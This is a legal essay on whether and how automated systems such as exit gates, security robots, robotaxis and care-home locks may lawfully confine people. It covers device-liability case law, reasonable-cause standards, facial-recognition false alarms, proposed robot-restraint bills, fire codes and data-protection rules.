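The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards don't apply when a daughter fits the same lock to her mother's own house. If the lock deprived her mother of liberty, the daughter would need an order from the Court of Protection. Sales and Simler thought that restrictions in a person's own home would have to be more severe to count as a deprivation of liberty, for example a combination of restraint, medication and seclusion. Locking a woman with dementia in alone all night comes uncomfortably close, and even if a court did not call it a deprivation of liberty, it might be neither proportionate nor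 in her best interests.

In an American nursing home, the front-door lock would probably not be a physical restraint under the federal definition, because it isn't attached or adjacent to the resident's body. Confining her to her room against her will could be "involuntary seclusion", which federal rules also forbid. The emergency rule would cover stopping her on the first night, when someone finds her halfway to the road. It would not cover locking the door every night for a year, because by then the home has had time to get a decision from her guardian or whoever else state law allows to decide for her.

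## Does the owner's permission cover a machine acting alone?

The shopkeeper's privilege, citizen's arrest and necessity all assume a person at the scene using their own judgment. If a gate or robot holds someone while nobody is watching, its operator has to show that the permission still applies. Courts have spent two centuries on a simpler version of this question, which is what an owner may leave behind to guard unattended property.

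### Spring guns and barbed wire

Bertha Briney inherited an Iowa farmhouse in 1957 that then stood empty. For ten years intruders broke its windows and took household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded it up and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to an iron bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun blew away part of his leg.

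Katko pleaded guilty to larceny, but he also sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensatory and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971, reprinted by LSU Law). Chief Justice Moore quoted the Restatement's commentary on section 85, under which an owner may not use deadly force against someone who threatens only property, and cannot do by machine what he could not do in person. Justice Larson dissented, arguing that the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot an intruder or only to scare one. Edward Briney had testified that he didn't intend to injure anyone, but he had loaded and hidden the gun.

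Bohlen and Burns (1926) explained in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* why the law is harder on devices than on guards. A guard can tell a burglar from a lost visitor, give a warning, and use only the force needed, while a spring gun can do none of this. In *Pierce v. Commonwealth* (1923), a Virginia shopkeeper's spring gun killed a policeman who was trying the shop door.

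Owners have more latitude with mild devices. Bohlen and Burns found no case in which an owner was liable to a trespasser cut by barbed wire or broken glass, even though the owner could not legally have cut a harmless trespasser in person. They thought this was right because the injury is slight, people expect such barriers, and no owner can guard a whole boundary. So the popular rule that a device may do no more than its owner could do in person is accurate for dangerous devices but slightly too strict for mild ones.

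Under Section 84 of the Second Restatement, an owner may use a device that is unlikely to kill or seriously injure anyone if such a device is reasonably necessary to keep intruders out, the particular device is reasonable in the circumstances, and it is either customary or the owner has taken reasonable care to warn likely intruders about it. Section 85 protects an owner who uses a deadly device only if the intruder was in fact someone he could lawfully have shot in person.

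Section 3.06(5) of the Model Penal Code sets a similar rule on devices for criminal cases and bars deadly devices altogether. Hawaii and Tennessee have adopted versions of it, according to Hawaii State Legislature's *Use of force for the protection of property* and Counsel Stack's *Use of device to protect property*. The commentary to Hawaii's statute notes that the state's courts had previously let an owner use a device to do whatever he could have done if present.

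The Model Penal Code requires anyone who confines a person to protect property to take "all reasonable measures" to end the confinement as soon as he knows he can do so without risk to the property, unless the confined person is under arrest on a criminal charge (§ 3.06(4)).

### From keeping people out to keeping them in

The device rules fit fairly well when a warehouse door locks behind a burglar, since he is an intruder and a locked door does him little harm. They fit a supermarket's exit gate much less well, because section 84 is about preventing intrusion and the shopper came in at the store's invitation, by its own entrance. Bohlen and Burns knew of no case in which an owner had blocked a prepared entrance with a dangerous barrier, but they thought an owner who did so should be liable to lawful visitors unless he had told them about it. An exit that stays shut would surprise a shopper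 in a similar way, though it would hurt her less.

Notice is therefore important, partly because gates that check whether customers have paid are still unusual. In 1899 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, could treat barbed wire as common knowledge, but a store can't yet assume the same of this software. Notice only replaces the warning that a guard would have given. Bohlen and Burns insisted that no warning, however clear, would let an owner use a device to shoot a trespasser he could not lawfully shoot in person. By the same reasoning, a store that could hold a suspect for ten minutes doesn't gain the right to hold her for an hour by posting a sign that says so.

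It has also become harder for owners to argue that they cannot watch all their property. A farmer in 1926 could not watch every fence, but a remote worker can now look through any of a company's cameras within seconds. Knightscope, which makes patrol robots, advertises a sequence that runs from autonomous detection through "verified human command" to a physical response. If vendors sell human checking as a standard feature, an operator will have difficulty arguing that it was impractical.

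Under the Model Penal Code's rule on confinement, the duty to open the gate arises once the operator "knows" that it is safe to do so. A judge is unlikely to accept that the duty never arose because no employee was watching. Arranging for somebody to find out is itself a reasonable measure, and the operator chose not to take it.

### Whose reasonable belief?

Most of the permissions require a reasonable belief or reasonable cause, and it is unclear who holds the belief when a machine acts alone. If a camera system closes a gate on a customer and no employee sees it happen, there are at least four views on whether the store can claim a privilege.

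The most traditional view is that a human being must form the belief that justifies force. In *State v. Green* (1921), the South Carolina Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whose spring gun had killed an intruder in an empty house. The court pointed out that if he had been there, he would have had to show both that a reasonable person would have feared for his life and that he himself did. Bohlen and Burns found this puzzling at first, because an owner is not liable for a human deputy's reasonable mistake. They came to agree with the court because, however suspicious an intruder looks, someone on the spot might have realised he was harmless, and a device removes that chance.

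English law on police arrests supports the same conclusion. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally suspect the person, and that an order from a superior is not enough by itself. But the officer may rely on what others have told him, and in 2001 the Court of Appeal accepted that an entry on the police national computer could provide reasonable grounds for suspicion. A guard could presumably rely on an alert in the same way.

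The main weakness of requiring a human belief is that people tend to believe what they see on a screen. In 2023, security staff at a casino in Reno, Nevada, detained a truck driver named Jason Killinger after facial recognition software reported a 100% match with a man the casino had banned. A police officer then arrested him, although he was carrying identification in his own name, and his fingerprints later proved who he was. Several people held the required belief, but that did not protect Killinger. The requirement protects people only if the employee has to check something other than the alert.

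Alternatively, the operator's belief when it deployed the system might be enough to justify a detention. A store that has tested its software on thousands of customers may have better grounds for suspicion than a guard with a hunch. Similarly, American courts already allow anticipatory warrants, which a judge issues before the event that will trigger the search. The alarm statutes in Georgia and Florida work similarly.

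A belief the store formed in March can't be about a customer who enters in June. The store believed that most of the people its gate stopped would be thieves, but *Coblyn* required facts about the particular person. If an advance belief were generally enough, the alarm statutes would hardly have been necessary. Advance belief works much better for safety, because the relevant fact is the same for everyone. An engineer who programs a robotaxi to keep its doors shut at 65 miles an hour knows that getting out would be dangerous for any rider, so no remote worker needs to confirm it each time.

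Another option is to hold the machine to the standard of a reasonable person in its place. Ayres and Balkin's proposal that the law hold AI programs to objective standards supports this approach. The customer is equally confined whether a guard or a gate made the mistake, so it seems odd for the operator's liability to depend on which it was. The test would also be easy to apply to a system that records everything, because a jury could watch the video and decide whether a reasonable person would have stopped her.

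Courts may find it hard to judge a machine's suspicion by what a reasonable person would have seen. Software may flag a customer because of a pattern across hundreds of measurements that no human could perceive, and a jury can't say whether a reasonable person would have been suspicious of a score of 0.83. A reasonable person at the gate could also have done things the machine can't, such as asking the customer about a scarf in her bag or noticing that her toddler had put it there. If the court counts what a human would have discovered by asking, the operator will often lose.

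The strictest view is that no privilege exists unless a human decides to hold that particular person. Privileges are exceptions to the right to move about freely, and they exist partly because people have to act under pressure. An operator that designs its system months in advance is not under that pressure and can afford to pay for its mistakes. The rule would also be easy to apply, since the log would show whether anyone had pressed a button. But it would make a company liable for keeping a rider's door shut on the freeway before somebody approved it, and it would give a burglar a claim because the door that caught him was automatic. Even section 85, which is about guns, protects an owner whose device stops someone he could lawfully have stopped himself.

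The views lead to different results when nobody is watching. In the table, the operator is in California, where a private person may arrest someone who has actually committed a felony, even without having suspected them first, and the customers are suspected shoplifters.

| What the law requires | An actual burglar | An innocent customer who looks guilty on video | An innocent customer who does not |
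|---|---|---|---|
| A human belief, where the privilege calls for one | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| The operator's reasonable belief at deployment | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| What a reasonable person would have believed | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| A human decision in every case | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

A judge who followed the device cases would probably require a human belief, at least for mistaken stops. The operator would then bear the risk of its machine's mistakes, as the owner of a spring gun does. The judge might still excuse the first few seconds. A gate that closes, calls an attendant and opens as soon as she has looked in the bag is much like a tag alarm, and it holds the customer for about as long as a guard would take to walk over. The store could still be liable if the attendant never came.

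Bohlen and Burns mentioned an argument an operator could use to resist this conclusion. A man who fires carefully at a murderous attacker is not liable if he accidentally hits a bystander who appears without warning, so perhaps someone who sets a device carefully should not be liable to an innocent victim he could not have foreseen. They admitted that no decision supported this argument. It would not help a supermarket, which can foresee that its gate will stop innocent customers and can even estimate how many.

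### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a large store has 10,000 shoppers a day, and 50 of them try to leave with unpaid goods. The store's detector flags 45 of them, but it also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 9,950 shoppers, or about 100 people. The gate therefore stops about 145 people a day, and only 45 of them, or 31%, have unpaid goods.

This detector is right about 99% of shoppers, but that figure is high because almost all shoppers are honest and the detector lets most of them through. For a court considering reasonable cause, the relevant figure is the 31% for the people it stops.

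| Shoppers with unpaid goods | False-alarm rate | Correct stops | Wrong stops | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 45 | about 10 | 82% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

The last row shows what happens if the gate deters most thieves. The detector works as well as before, but only 8% of its stops are now correct because there are fewer thieves. A store that had adequate grounds for suspicion when it introduced its gate could lose them as theft falls, so it would have to keep measuring what share of its stops are correct.

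In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that probable cause can't be reduced to a percentage, so there is no fixed threshold for deciding whether the detector's 31% is enough. Police had found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was, and the Court held that they could arrest the front-seat passenger. If he was simply one of three equally likely suspects, the odds were about the same as the detector's, although the Court thought it reasonable to infer that the men were acting together. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), about a drug-sniffing dog, the Court also declined to require a particular set of records on the dog's accuracy. It held that a dog's satisfactory performance in certification or training can be enough reason to trust its alert, though the defendant must be able to challenge that evidence.

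So 31% is not negligible, particularly because the alarm is evidence about the individual customer. It raises the chance that she has unpaid goods about sixtyfold, from 0.5% to 31%. But not everyone with unpaid goods is stealing. Some of the 45 will have forgotten the bottled water at the bottom of the trolley, or scanned something that failed to register. If a third of them made honest mistakes, only about one stop in five catches a thief.

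It makes sense to weigh the percentage against what the store does to people. A 31% chance easily justifies an attendant asking to see a receipt, but it is a poor reason to lock somebody in for ten minutes when the store does that to about 100 innocent customers a day, or some 36,000 a year. At 82%, the store has a good case for reasonable cause, although it would still have to hold people briefly and in a reasonable manner. At 8%, a store that knew its own figures could hardly claim reasonable cause. Most judges would probably be uncomfortable with 31% if the gate were the only evidence, though none has had to decide the question.

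A quick human check can greatly raise the share of stopped customers who have unpaid goods. Suppose an attendant glances at each bag and receipt, clears 90 of the 100 innocent customers, and mistakenly clears two of the 45 with unpaid goods. That leaves 53 people, of whom 43, or 81%, have unpaid goods. A detector ten times better would give nearly the same result. The 90 innocent customers still wait at a closed gate, but only for seconds.

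### Rite Aid and the facial recognition cases

The best-known American enforcement action over such errors is against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that banned the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used cameras in hundreds of stores to look for people in its database of suspected wrongdoers. It also alleged that employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police, and that they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

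The FTC alleged that in one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for the same person's image. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in only a limited number of stores. Because it settled, no court tested the claims. The FTC's central complaint was that the company had not checked how often its alerts were wrong, and that failure would damage any store's claim to reasonable cause. A shopper with Rite Aid's records would have had plenty of evidence of a faulty detector, which the shopper in *Mitchell* lacked.

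Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 New Zealand supermarkets during 2024, and the country's Privacy Commissioner reported on the trial in June 2025. The cameras made about 226 million scans and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%. The 534 unconfirmed alerts were about three in ten of all alerts, but only one for every 420,000 scans or so. The Commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act, largely because of its safeguards, which included requiring two trained employees to agree on a match before anyone acted. Even so, staff at a Rotorua store wrongly identified a shopper named Te Ani Solomon as a thief.

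London's Metropolitan Police did far better in the year to September 2025. Its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which only ten were false by its own count, so over 99% were correct. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, so the good average may hide a worse record for one group. The result shows that a high share of correct alerts is possible, but not that a supermarket would achieve it, since the police choose their own watchlists, set a strict threshold and station officers beside the cameras to compare faces before stopping anyone.

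A false-match rate also leaves out mistakes made before or after the match. In 2025 two Home Bargains stores in Manchester ejected Danielle Horan. The software had recognised her correctly, but staff had wrongly put her on a watchlist over about £10 worth of toilet roll that she had paid for. In early 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after an alert about somebody else. The company blamed human error and said its system was 99.98% accurate.

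If the 99.98% figure meant the software wrongly flagged two people in every 10,000, a store with 10,000 customers a day would get two false alerts daily. Most alerts would be correct only if more than two listed offenders came in each day. A judge therefore couldn't decide from that figure alone whether a guard had reasonable cause.

Human checks can also fail because the message doesn't get through. In October 2025, software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old's bag of crisps for a gun. Reviewers had cancelled the alert, but the principal had not realised this, and armed police handcuffed the boy. An operator who relies on a human's belief should therefore expect a court to ask who held that belief, what they were looking at, and when.

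### How much force a machine may use

Even if the owner's permission covers a machine, its operator must keep to the permitted level of force. Under section 77 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a person defending property may use reasonable force that is unlikely to kill or seriously injure, and must normally ask the intruder to stop first. A robot with a speaker can make that request, but judging how much force is reasonable is harder, because a push that only moves a healthy adult can break an old woman's hip. In 2016 the parents of a 16-month-old boy said that a 300-pound Knightscope patrol robot had knocked him down at a California shopping mall and run over his foot. The company said that he had run into the robot.

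A robot's operator also cannot claim self-defence, the defence that most often justifies a guard in using more force. A guard can defend himself against a suspect who punches him, but a suspect who kicks a robot puts nobody in danger. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) point out in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* that a robot is property and has no right to protect itself as people do. Its operator can rely only on the much weaker right to defend property, which under *Katko* never extends to force likely to cause serious injury. A robot that meets resistance should therefore usually back off, even where a human guard could lawfully keep using force.

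The case for force is stronger when a person is in danger. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in Japan and the United States about robots that use force to protect someone from an immediate attack when retreat is impossible. Participants in both countries accepted such force, with some cultural differences. Their views agree with section 76 on defence of others, at least on when force is allowed, though they are not law. Because the survey concerned immediate attacks, it has little bearing on shoplifting.

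Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, has written that the law on the use of force fits robots badly. In Dallas in July 2016, police attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman. According to Joh's *Policing Police Robots* (2016), this was the first time American police had deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force, although an officer controlled it remotely. She said at the time that the legal framework "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats" (Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*). An officer a hundred yards from the danger can't easily claim he had to act in a split second.

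In *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017), Joh examined private companies' use of security robots. The problem is in some ways worse there, because the Fourth Amendment's limits on force don't normally bind a company's guards, and a company can put a robot on patrol without asking voters or a city council. A company also has no general power to use deadly force to catch a thief, so it can't legitimately give a robot a lethal weapon for that purpose. The operator of an armed robot would have to rely on defence of others and show that somebody's life was at stake.

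A simple answer would be to ban such machines from using any force. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, proposes this for police robots, including a ban on "pushing, nudging, or pressing" people. Applied to private security, the rule would still allow a robot to film a suspect, talk to him and call for help. But it would hamper care robots, which have to touch people to be useful, and would forbid a robot to push a child out of the path of a car. Banning only force used for security would avoid most of these problems.

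### Resisting or damaging the machine

A person may use reasonable force against a robot that is about to hurt them. Confinement can also count as force. Pennsylvania's criminal code defines "unlawful force" to include confinement without consent that amounts to a crime or a tort, unless the person using it has a privilege to do so. A person unlawfully held by a gate can therefore argue that they were entitled to push it open.

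Froomkin and Colangelo (2014), in *Self-Defense Against Robots*, considered how far people may go when the threat is less clear, such as when a drone might be spying on them. They thought the right to defend one's privacy should be quite broad, because the recording would be gone before anyone could get to court. According to Zhu and colleagues, American courts have not generally accepted that argument and still expect an imminent physical threat.

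The damage must also be in proportion to the harm. Froomkin told an interviewer that a person may damage a drone only if its value is "in the neighborhood" of the harm they fear, so an expensive-looking drone gets more protection (GE's *Robot Law Preventing Serious and Subtle Threats*). Zhu and colleagues allow more damage when someone fears physical injury, because a person's safety outweighs property, and think that even a lesser threat to a human can justify destroying the robot. The two positions are mostly compatible, since the harm of a broken arm outweighs the value of nearly any robot, but they differ over a shopper who is merely stuck. She has a good defence if she bends a gate's plastic arm after calling for help for ten minutes, but probably none if she wrecks the checkout system to get out a minute sooner. If a robotaxi rider breaks a window, it makes sense to weigh the harm she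 fears against the cost of the window, not the price of the car.

A detained person may also do only what is necessary to get free. A rider who knew she could pull a manual release, for example, had no need to break the window. A person has no right to fight back if the operator is holding her lawfully. Under the shopkeeper's privilege, a store with reasonable cause can lawfully hold even an innocent customer, and she usually can't tell whether it has that cause. Her safest course is to say clearly that she wants to leave, press whatever button there is, and film the gate.

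People will probably misjudge robots for some time, because they have years of practice reading one another's movements and almost none reading a robot's. Zhu and colleagues describe a tired person walking home at night while a robot follows quietly at a constant distance, because it is programmed to keep clear of people. Then it speeds up to overtake. The person could reasonably think it was attacking and hit it, and a court might well excuse them even though the robot was behaving exactly as its designers intended.

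Froomkin and Colangelo would reduce these mistakes by banning armed robots and requiring lights and other markings that show what a robot can do, plus a chip and serial number that identify its owner. The markings would help people judge whether a robot can hurt them. The serial number would help someone who has been held by a robot identify its owner, which they must do before they can sue.

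## Statutes and safety rules that apply whatever the excuse

A valid shopkeeper's privilege can protect a store against a claim of false imprisonment, but it does not excuse a fire code violation. Fire codes, vehicle standards, data protection law and licensing rules all limit how a machine may hold people, and few of them make an exception for an operator with a good reason. Lawmakers in some American states have also written bills specifically about robots, including one that would make restraining a person by robot a crime in itself.

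### The Massachusetts robot bill

Massachusetts House bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would forbid anyone to knowingly use a robotic device to physically restrain, or try to restrain, another person. The bill defines a robotic device as one "capable of locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that works at a distance from its operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.

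A first offence carries up to two and a half years in a house of correction (a county jail), a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A repeat offender could get ten years in state prison and a $15,000 fine. A failed attempt carries the same penalties, so an operator could face them even if the robot lunges at a shopper and misses.

The rest of the bill is mostly about weapons. Anyone who knowingly makes, sells, owns or operates an armed robot would serve at least 18 months. The exemptions cover the US defense department and its contractors, the Massachusetts National Guard, and people to whom the attorney general grants a waiver for education, entertainment or research into stopping armed robots. The police are exempt only for armed robots that dispose of bombs or destroy property when somebody's life is in danger. None of these exemptions covers a police officer who pins a suspect with an unarmed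 robot, and the ban on restraint applies to officials as well as private people. Shops, carers, taxi companies and people acting in an emergency have no exemption.

Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or a court order, and a plaintiff who won would recover lawyer's fees. For detentions by machine, the fees may matter more than the prison terms, because a lawyer might take even a very small case if the store had to pay the fees.

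### A robotaxi, a gate and a care robot under the bill

A robotaxi is clearly a robotic device. A remote worker who locks the doors to hold a rider for the police has knowingly used it to restrain him, but nobody has knowingly restrained a rider if the doors jam. The harder case is a car that keeps its doors locked at 65 miles an hour while a sober rider demands to get out. The bill's literal wording covers this too, although a prosecution seems very unlikely.

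A judge would probably find that the definition doesn't cover an exit gate, though this is a closer call. The gate fits the wording because its arm moves, it responds to a sensor, and nobody needs to be near it. But "movement" appears in a list with locomotion, navigation and flight, which suggests a machine that travels. The debate supports this reading. Representative Michael Day's examples on the House floor were a man who planned to attack a Tennessee energy substation with a drone bomb and a teenager who planned to fly explosives into a Phoenix pride parade, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). Courts also tend to read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

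A care robot that parks across a resident's bedroom door is a robotic device if its operator is somewhere else. It may not be one if a carer is standing beside it with the controls, which is odd because the resident is just as stuck. The bill also doesn't define "physically restrain". A robot that holds a frail man steady while lifting him out of bed does restrain him in a sense. Nobody would call that a crime if he agreed to the lift, but the question is much harder if he has dementia and is pushing the robot's arm away, and the bill gives carers no defence like the one in England's Mental Capacity Act.

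### Whether the old excuses would survive

The shopkeeper's privilege probably would not be a defence to a civil suit under H.5444. The Massachusetts statute that the store relied on in *Coblyn* is a defence to an action for false arrest or false imprisonment, and a shopper's suit under H.5444 would be neither.

The store's best reply is that the restraint clause should be read in light of the rest of its sentence, which also bans using a robot to threaten a crime or to criminally harass someone. Both of those are wrong whatever tool a person uses, so perhaps "physically restrain" likewise covers only restraint that was already unlawful. But the drafters wrote "criminally harass" and did not write "unlawfully restrain", though that one extra word would have exempted lawful detentions. The argument could go either way, and a store would be unwise to rely on it when a prison term is at stake.

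A necessity defence has a better chance. Massachusetts courts allow it if the defendant faced a clear and imminent danger, reasonably expected to avert it, had no effective legal alternative, and the legislature has not deliberately ruled the defence out. Only the last condition is in doubt. A prosecutor could point out that lawmakers considered imminent threats to life and made an exception only for police, and only for destroying property, but that is weak evidence that they meant to jail someone whose robot held a child back from a road.

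If the privilege no longer applies but necessity does, a guard could lawfully hold a suspected thief for ten minutes, while a guard who used a robot to do the same would commit a crime. That result has some merit, because it avoids the question of who held the reasonable belief and matches the view that no machine should hold anyone unless life or limb is in danger. But the bill would be better if it stated this rule explicitly. A short exemption for preventing imminent injury, and another for care that meets existing rules, would remove most of the strange results above.

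### Where the bills stand

The House passed H.5444 on 20 May 2026 by 155 votes to 1, according to Speaker Ron Mariano's announcement, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee the next day, which was its last recorded action as of 2 September (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*, 2026).

Massachusetts bill H.5444 has probably missed its best chance of passing. After 31 July, the two chambers can hold formal votes only on spending bills, the governor's vetoes and amendments, and compromises they had begun negotiating by that date, as Lisinski (2026) explains in *July is here, and that means it's busy season again*. The Senate had not passed its own version of the bill, so there was nothing to negotiate. The bill can still pass in an informal session until the term ends on 6 January 2027, but one lawmaker's objection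 is enough to stall it. In *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, the law firm Mintz suggested another route, folding the bill into a larger economic development package.

The bill has support from the robotics industry, which is unusual for a criminal statute. An earlier version, which the ACLU of Massachusetts publicised, had the same ban on restraint but only fines of $5,000 to $25,000, and its sponsors said robotics companies supported it. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, testified for the Senate version in 2025. Several manufacturers, including Unitree, pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots, but the pledge did not cover holding people.

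A similar New York bill, S3133, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would also ban the use of a robot or drone to restrain a human being, but the penalty is civil. The Massachusetts ban applies only to someone who acts knowingly, whereas the New York bill puts the word "knowingly" in the clause on penalties and not in the ban itself, so a person who sues might not have to prove knowledge. The woman whom a patrol robot kept in a shop for 15 minutes without anyone telling it to has no good claim for false imprisonment, but she might have a claim under S3133. The shop would answer that "using" a robot to restrain a person implies meaning to restrain them.

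California's AB 2681 had no restraint clause. AGORA's *California AB 2681 (Weapons Robotic Devices 2024)* (2024), an unofficial copy, shows a ban on armed robots, with fines that are small for a company. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024 because he thought it would limit useful police work, according to Mintz. Even if he had signed it, the bill would not have affected a California gate or robotaxi.

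| | Massachusetts H.5444 | New York S3133 | California AB 2681 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans restraint by robot | Yes, if knowing | Yes | No |
| Main penalty | For restraint: up to 2½ years in jail, more for repeat offenders | For knowing violations: $25,000 to $100,000 | For armed robots: $100 to $2,000 |
| Private suits | Damages, court orders and lawyer's fees | Set damages of $500 to $2,000, punitive damages, court orders and lawyer's fees | None |
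| Position | Passed the House; with a Senate committee in September 2026 | Introduced in January 2025 | Vetoed in September 2024 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* on 30 November 2026. Even then, Guariglia (2026) wrote that lawmakers and residents across the United States were realising that no laws protect them from armed police robots.

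### Doors that have to open

The rules on exit doors, unlike the robot bills, are already in force nearly everywhere. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, many of whom ran to a stairway door that the owners kept locked. The International Building Code, a model code that most American states have adopted in some edition, now requires that people be able to open an exit door from the inside without a key, special knowledge or unusual effort.

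The main exception for shops is the delayed-release door. When somebody pushes it, an alarm sounds and the door stays shut for up to 15 seconds, or 30 if the local official approves. The door must not require a push of more than three seconds. It must release at once if the fire alarm or sprinklers go off or the power fails, and it must have a sign explaining how it works. The building needs sprinklers or automatic fire detection throughout. Shops, offices and warehouses may have these doors, but theatres and most schools may not.

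Once someone has pushed the door, the code does not let anyone cancel the 15-second countdown to its release. A remote worker who sees a man with a bag of stolen phones pushing on the door has only that long to get a guard there, and the store must let the door open on time even if the evidence against him is overwhelming. The shopkeeper's privilege allows a reasonable detention, but it does not let the store keep the door locked any longer. In practice, a store that wants to hold someone for ten minutes needs a person to do it.

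An unattended warehouse that seals every exit around an intruder until the police arrive would very likely violate California's building code, even if the intruder is a burglar and the operator has a respectable argument that the arrest was lawful. The burglar's guilt would not excuse the violation, because a fire could kill anyone trapped inside, including a cleaner nobody knew was there. Federal workplace rules also require that employees be able to open exit doors from inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge.

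Receipt gates come under the rules for turnstiles. A store can count a gate towards its required exits only if the gate turns freely when the power fails and when an employee in the area releases it by hand. Each gate then counts for at most 50 people, and all the gates together can supply no more than half of the building's required exit capacity. A store with plenty of ordinary doors can legally install receipt gates, but a store that confines a customer behind an unstaffed gate with its other doors blocked may be breaking the code.

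A wider exception lets hospitals and nursing homes keep a door locked, with no 15-second release, where patients' clinical needs require containment. The door must normally still unlock on a fire alarm or power failure and from a switch at the nursing station or a similar place, and nobody should have to pass through more than one such door to reach an exit. Psychiatric and dementia treatment areas don't need the automatic release if all clinical staff carry keys or codes. The exception depends on having staff to lead people out, so a home that buys smart locks in order to halve its night shift weakens the condition that makes the locks legal.

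In England, under the Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005, a business must not lock an emergency door so that people who need it cannot "easily and immediately" open it. Failing to comply is a crime if it puts someone at risk of death or serious injury in a fire, even if no fire happens.

A shopper held for five minutes behind a gate that violates the fire code usually can't recover damages for the violation itself if there was no fire, because the code is meant to prevent fire injuries, not delay. She can still use the violation as evidence that the store detained her unreasonably. The fire marshal can order the gate removed whether or not she sues.

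### Car doors and safety plans

American vehicle law is more permissive about locked doors. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 206 is mainly meant to keep doors from flying open in a crash. It requires each rear side door to have a lock that disables the inside handle when engaged, so that a child can't pull the handle and fall out. The control that releases the lock must be within easy reach of the driver or of the person sitting next to the door. Child locks are also legal.

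Because a robotaxi has no driver, the sensible reading is that the rider must be able to reach the door-lock control. A company that disabled it remotely could face action from both the federal regulator and the rider. But meeting the standard doesn't defeat a claim of false imprisonment, because a legal vehicle can still confine someone, as an ordinary car does when an adult is in the back with the child locks on.

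Electronic latches are the newer worry, because some stop working when a car loses power. China acted first, with a mandatory standard that its industry ministry issued early in 2026. It requires mechanical releases on the inside and outside of car doors, starting with new models in January 2027. In the United States, Representative Robin Kelly introduced a bill in January 2026 to require manual releases that people can easily find. A rule like China's would give riders a way out, though operators would still have to tell them about it.

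Besides regulating driverless cars themselves, California requires companies that carry the public in them to have a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission and a passenger safety plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (January 2026) contains the company's latest plan. Riders can press a "Pull over" button on the screen or in the app, and the car then looks for a safe place to stop. Rider Support typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. If an agent sees a rider commit what may be a crime, the agent ends the trip so that the car can pull over somewhere safe, and calls 911. The letter contains nothing about keeping the rider inside.

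That omission matters legally because a company must submit an updated plan if it intends to change its operations in a way that materially affects what the plan describes. Locking riders in until the police arrive would surely be such a change. Waymo would need approval from the commission's staff, and anyone could file a protest within 20 days. An operator that started doing it without approval would risk its permit, which is worth far more than any one rider's claim. California's motor vehicle department can act quickly, as it did in October 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then a rival of Waymo.

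The plan also produces evidence. Every contact with Rider Support creates a record, so a rider who asked to get out can find out when she asked and what the agent did. The plan shows some limits on agents, who can move a car remotely only in rare cases, such as from a freeway lane to the shoulder, and only at very low speed over a very short distance. An operator can cite these limits to explain why it didn't release someone sooner, though a court might ask why it hadn't built a better tool.

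Sometimes the law requires a machine to redirect people. Under AB 1777, a 2024 California statute, emergency officials can send a robotaxi company a message marking off an area, and since July 2026 the company has had two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A rider has no good grounds to object if her car turns away from a wildfire against her wishes, but the statute gives no power to keep her in the car once it has stopped somewhere safe.

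### Decisions made only by a machine

European law instead restricts the decisions a machine may make alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can normally demand that a human review the decision. The rules for facial recognition are stricter.

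A gate that checks whether a barcode is on today's list may not process personal data, in which case article 22 does not apply. A gate that recognises a shopper's face and stays shut does process personal data. Whether its decision is significant enough for article 22 depends on the consequences for the shopper. A five-second wait surely isn't, but ten minutes of confinement or an automatic call to the police very likely is.

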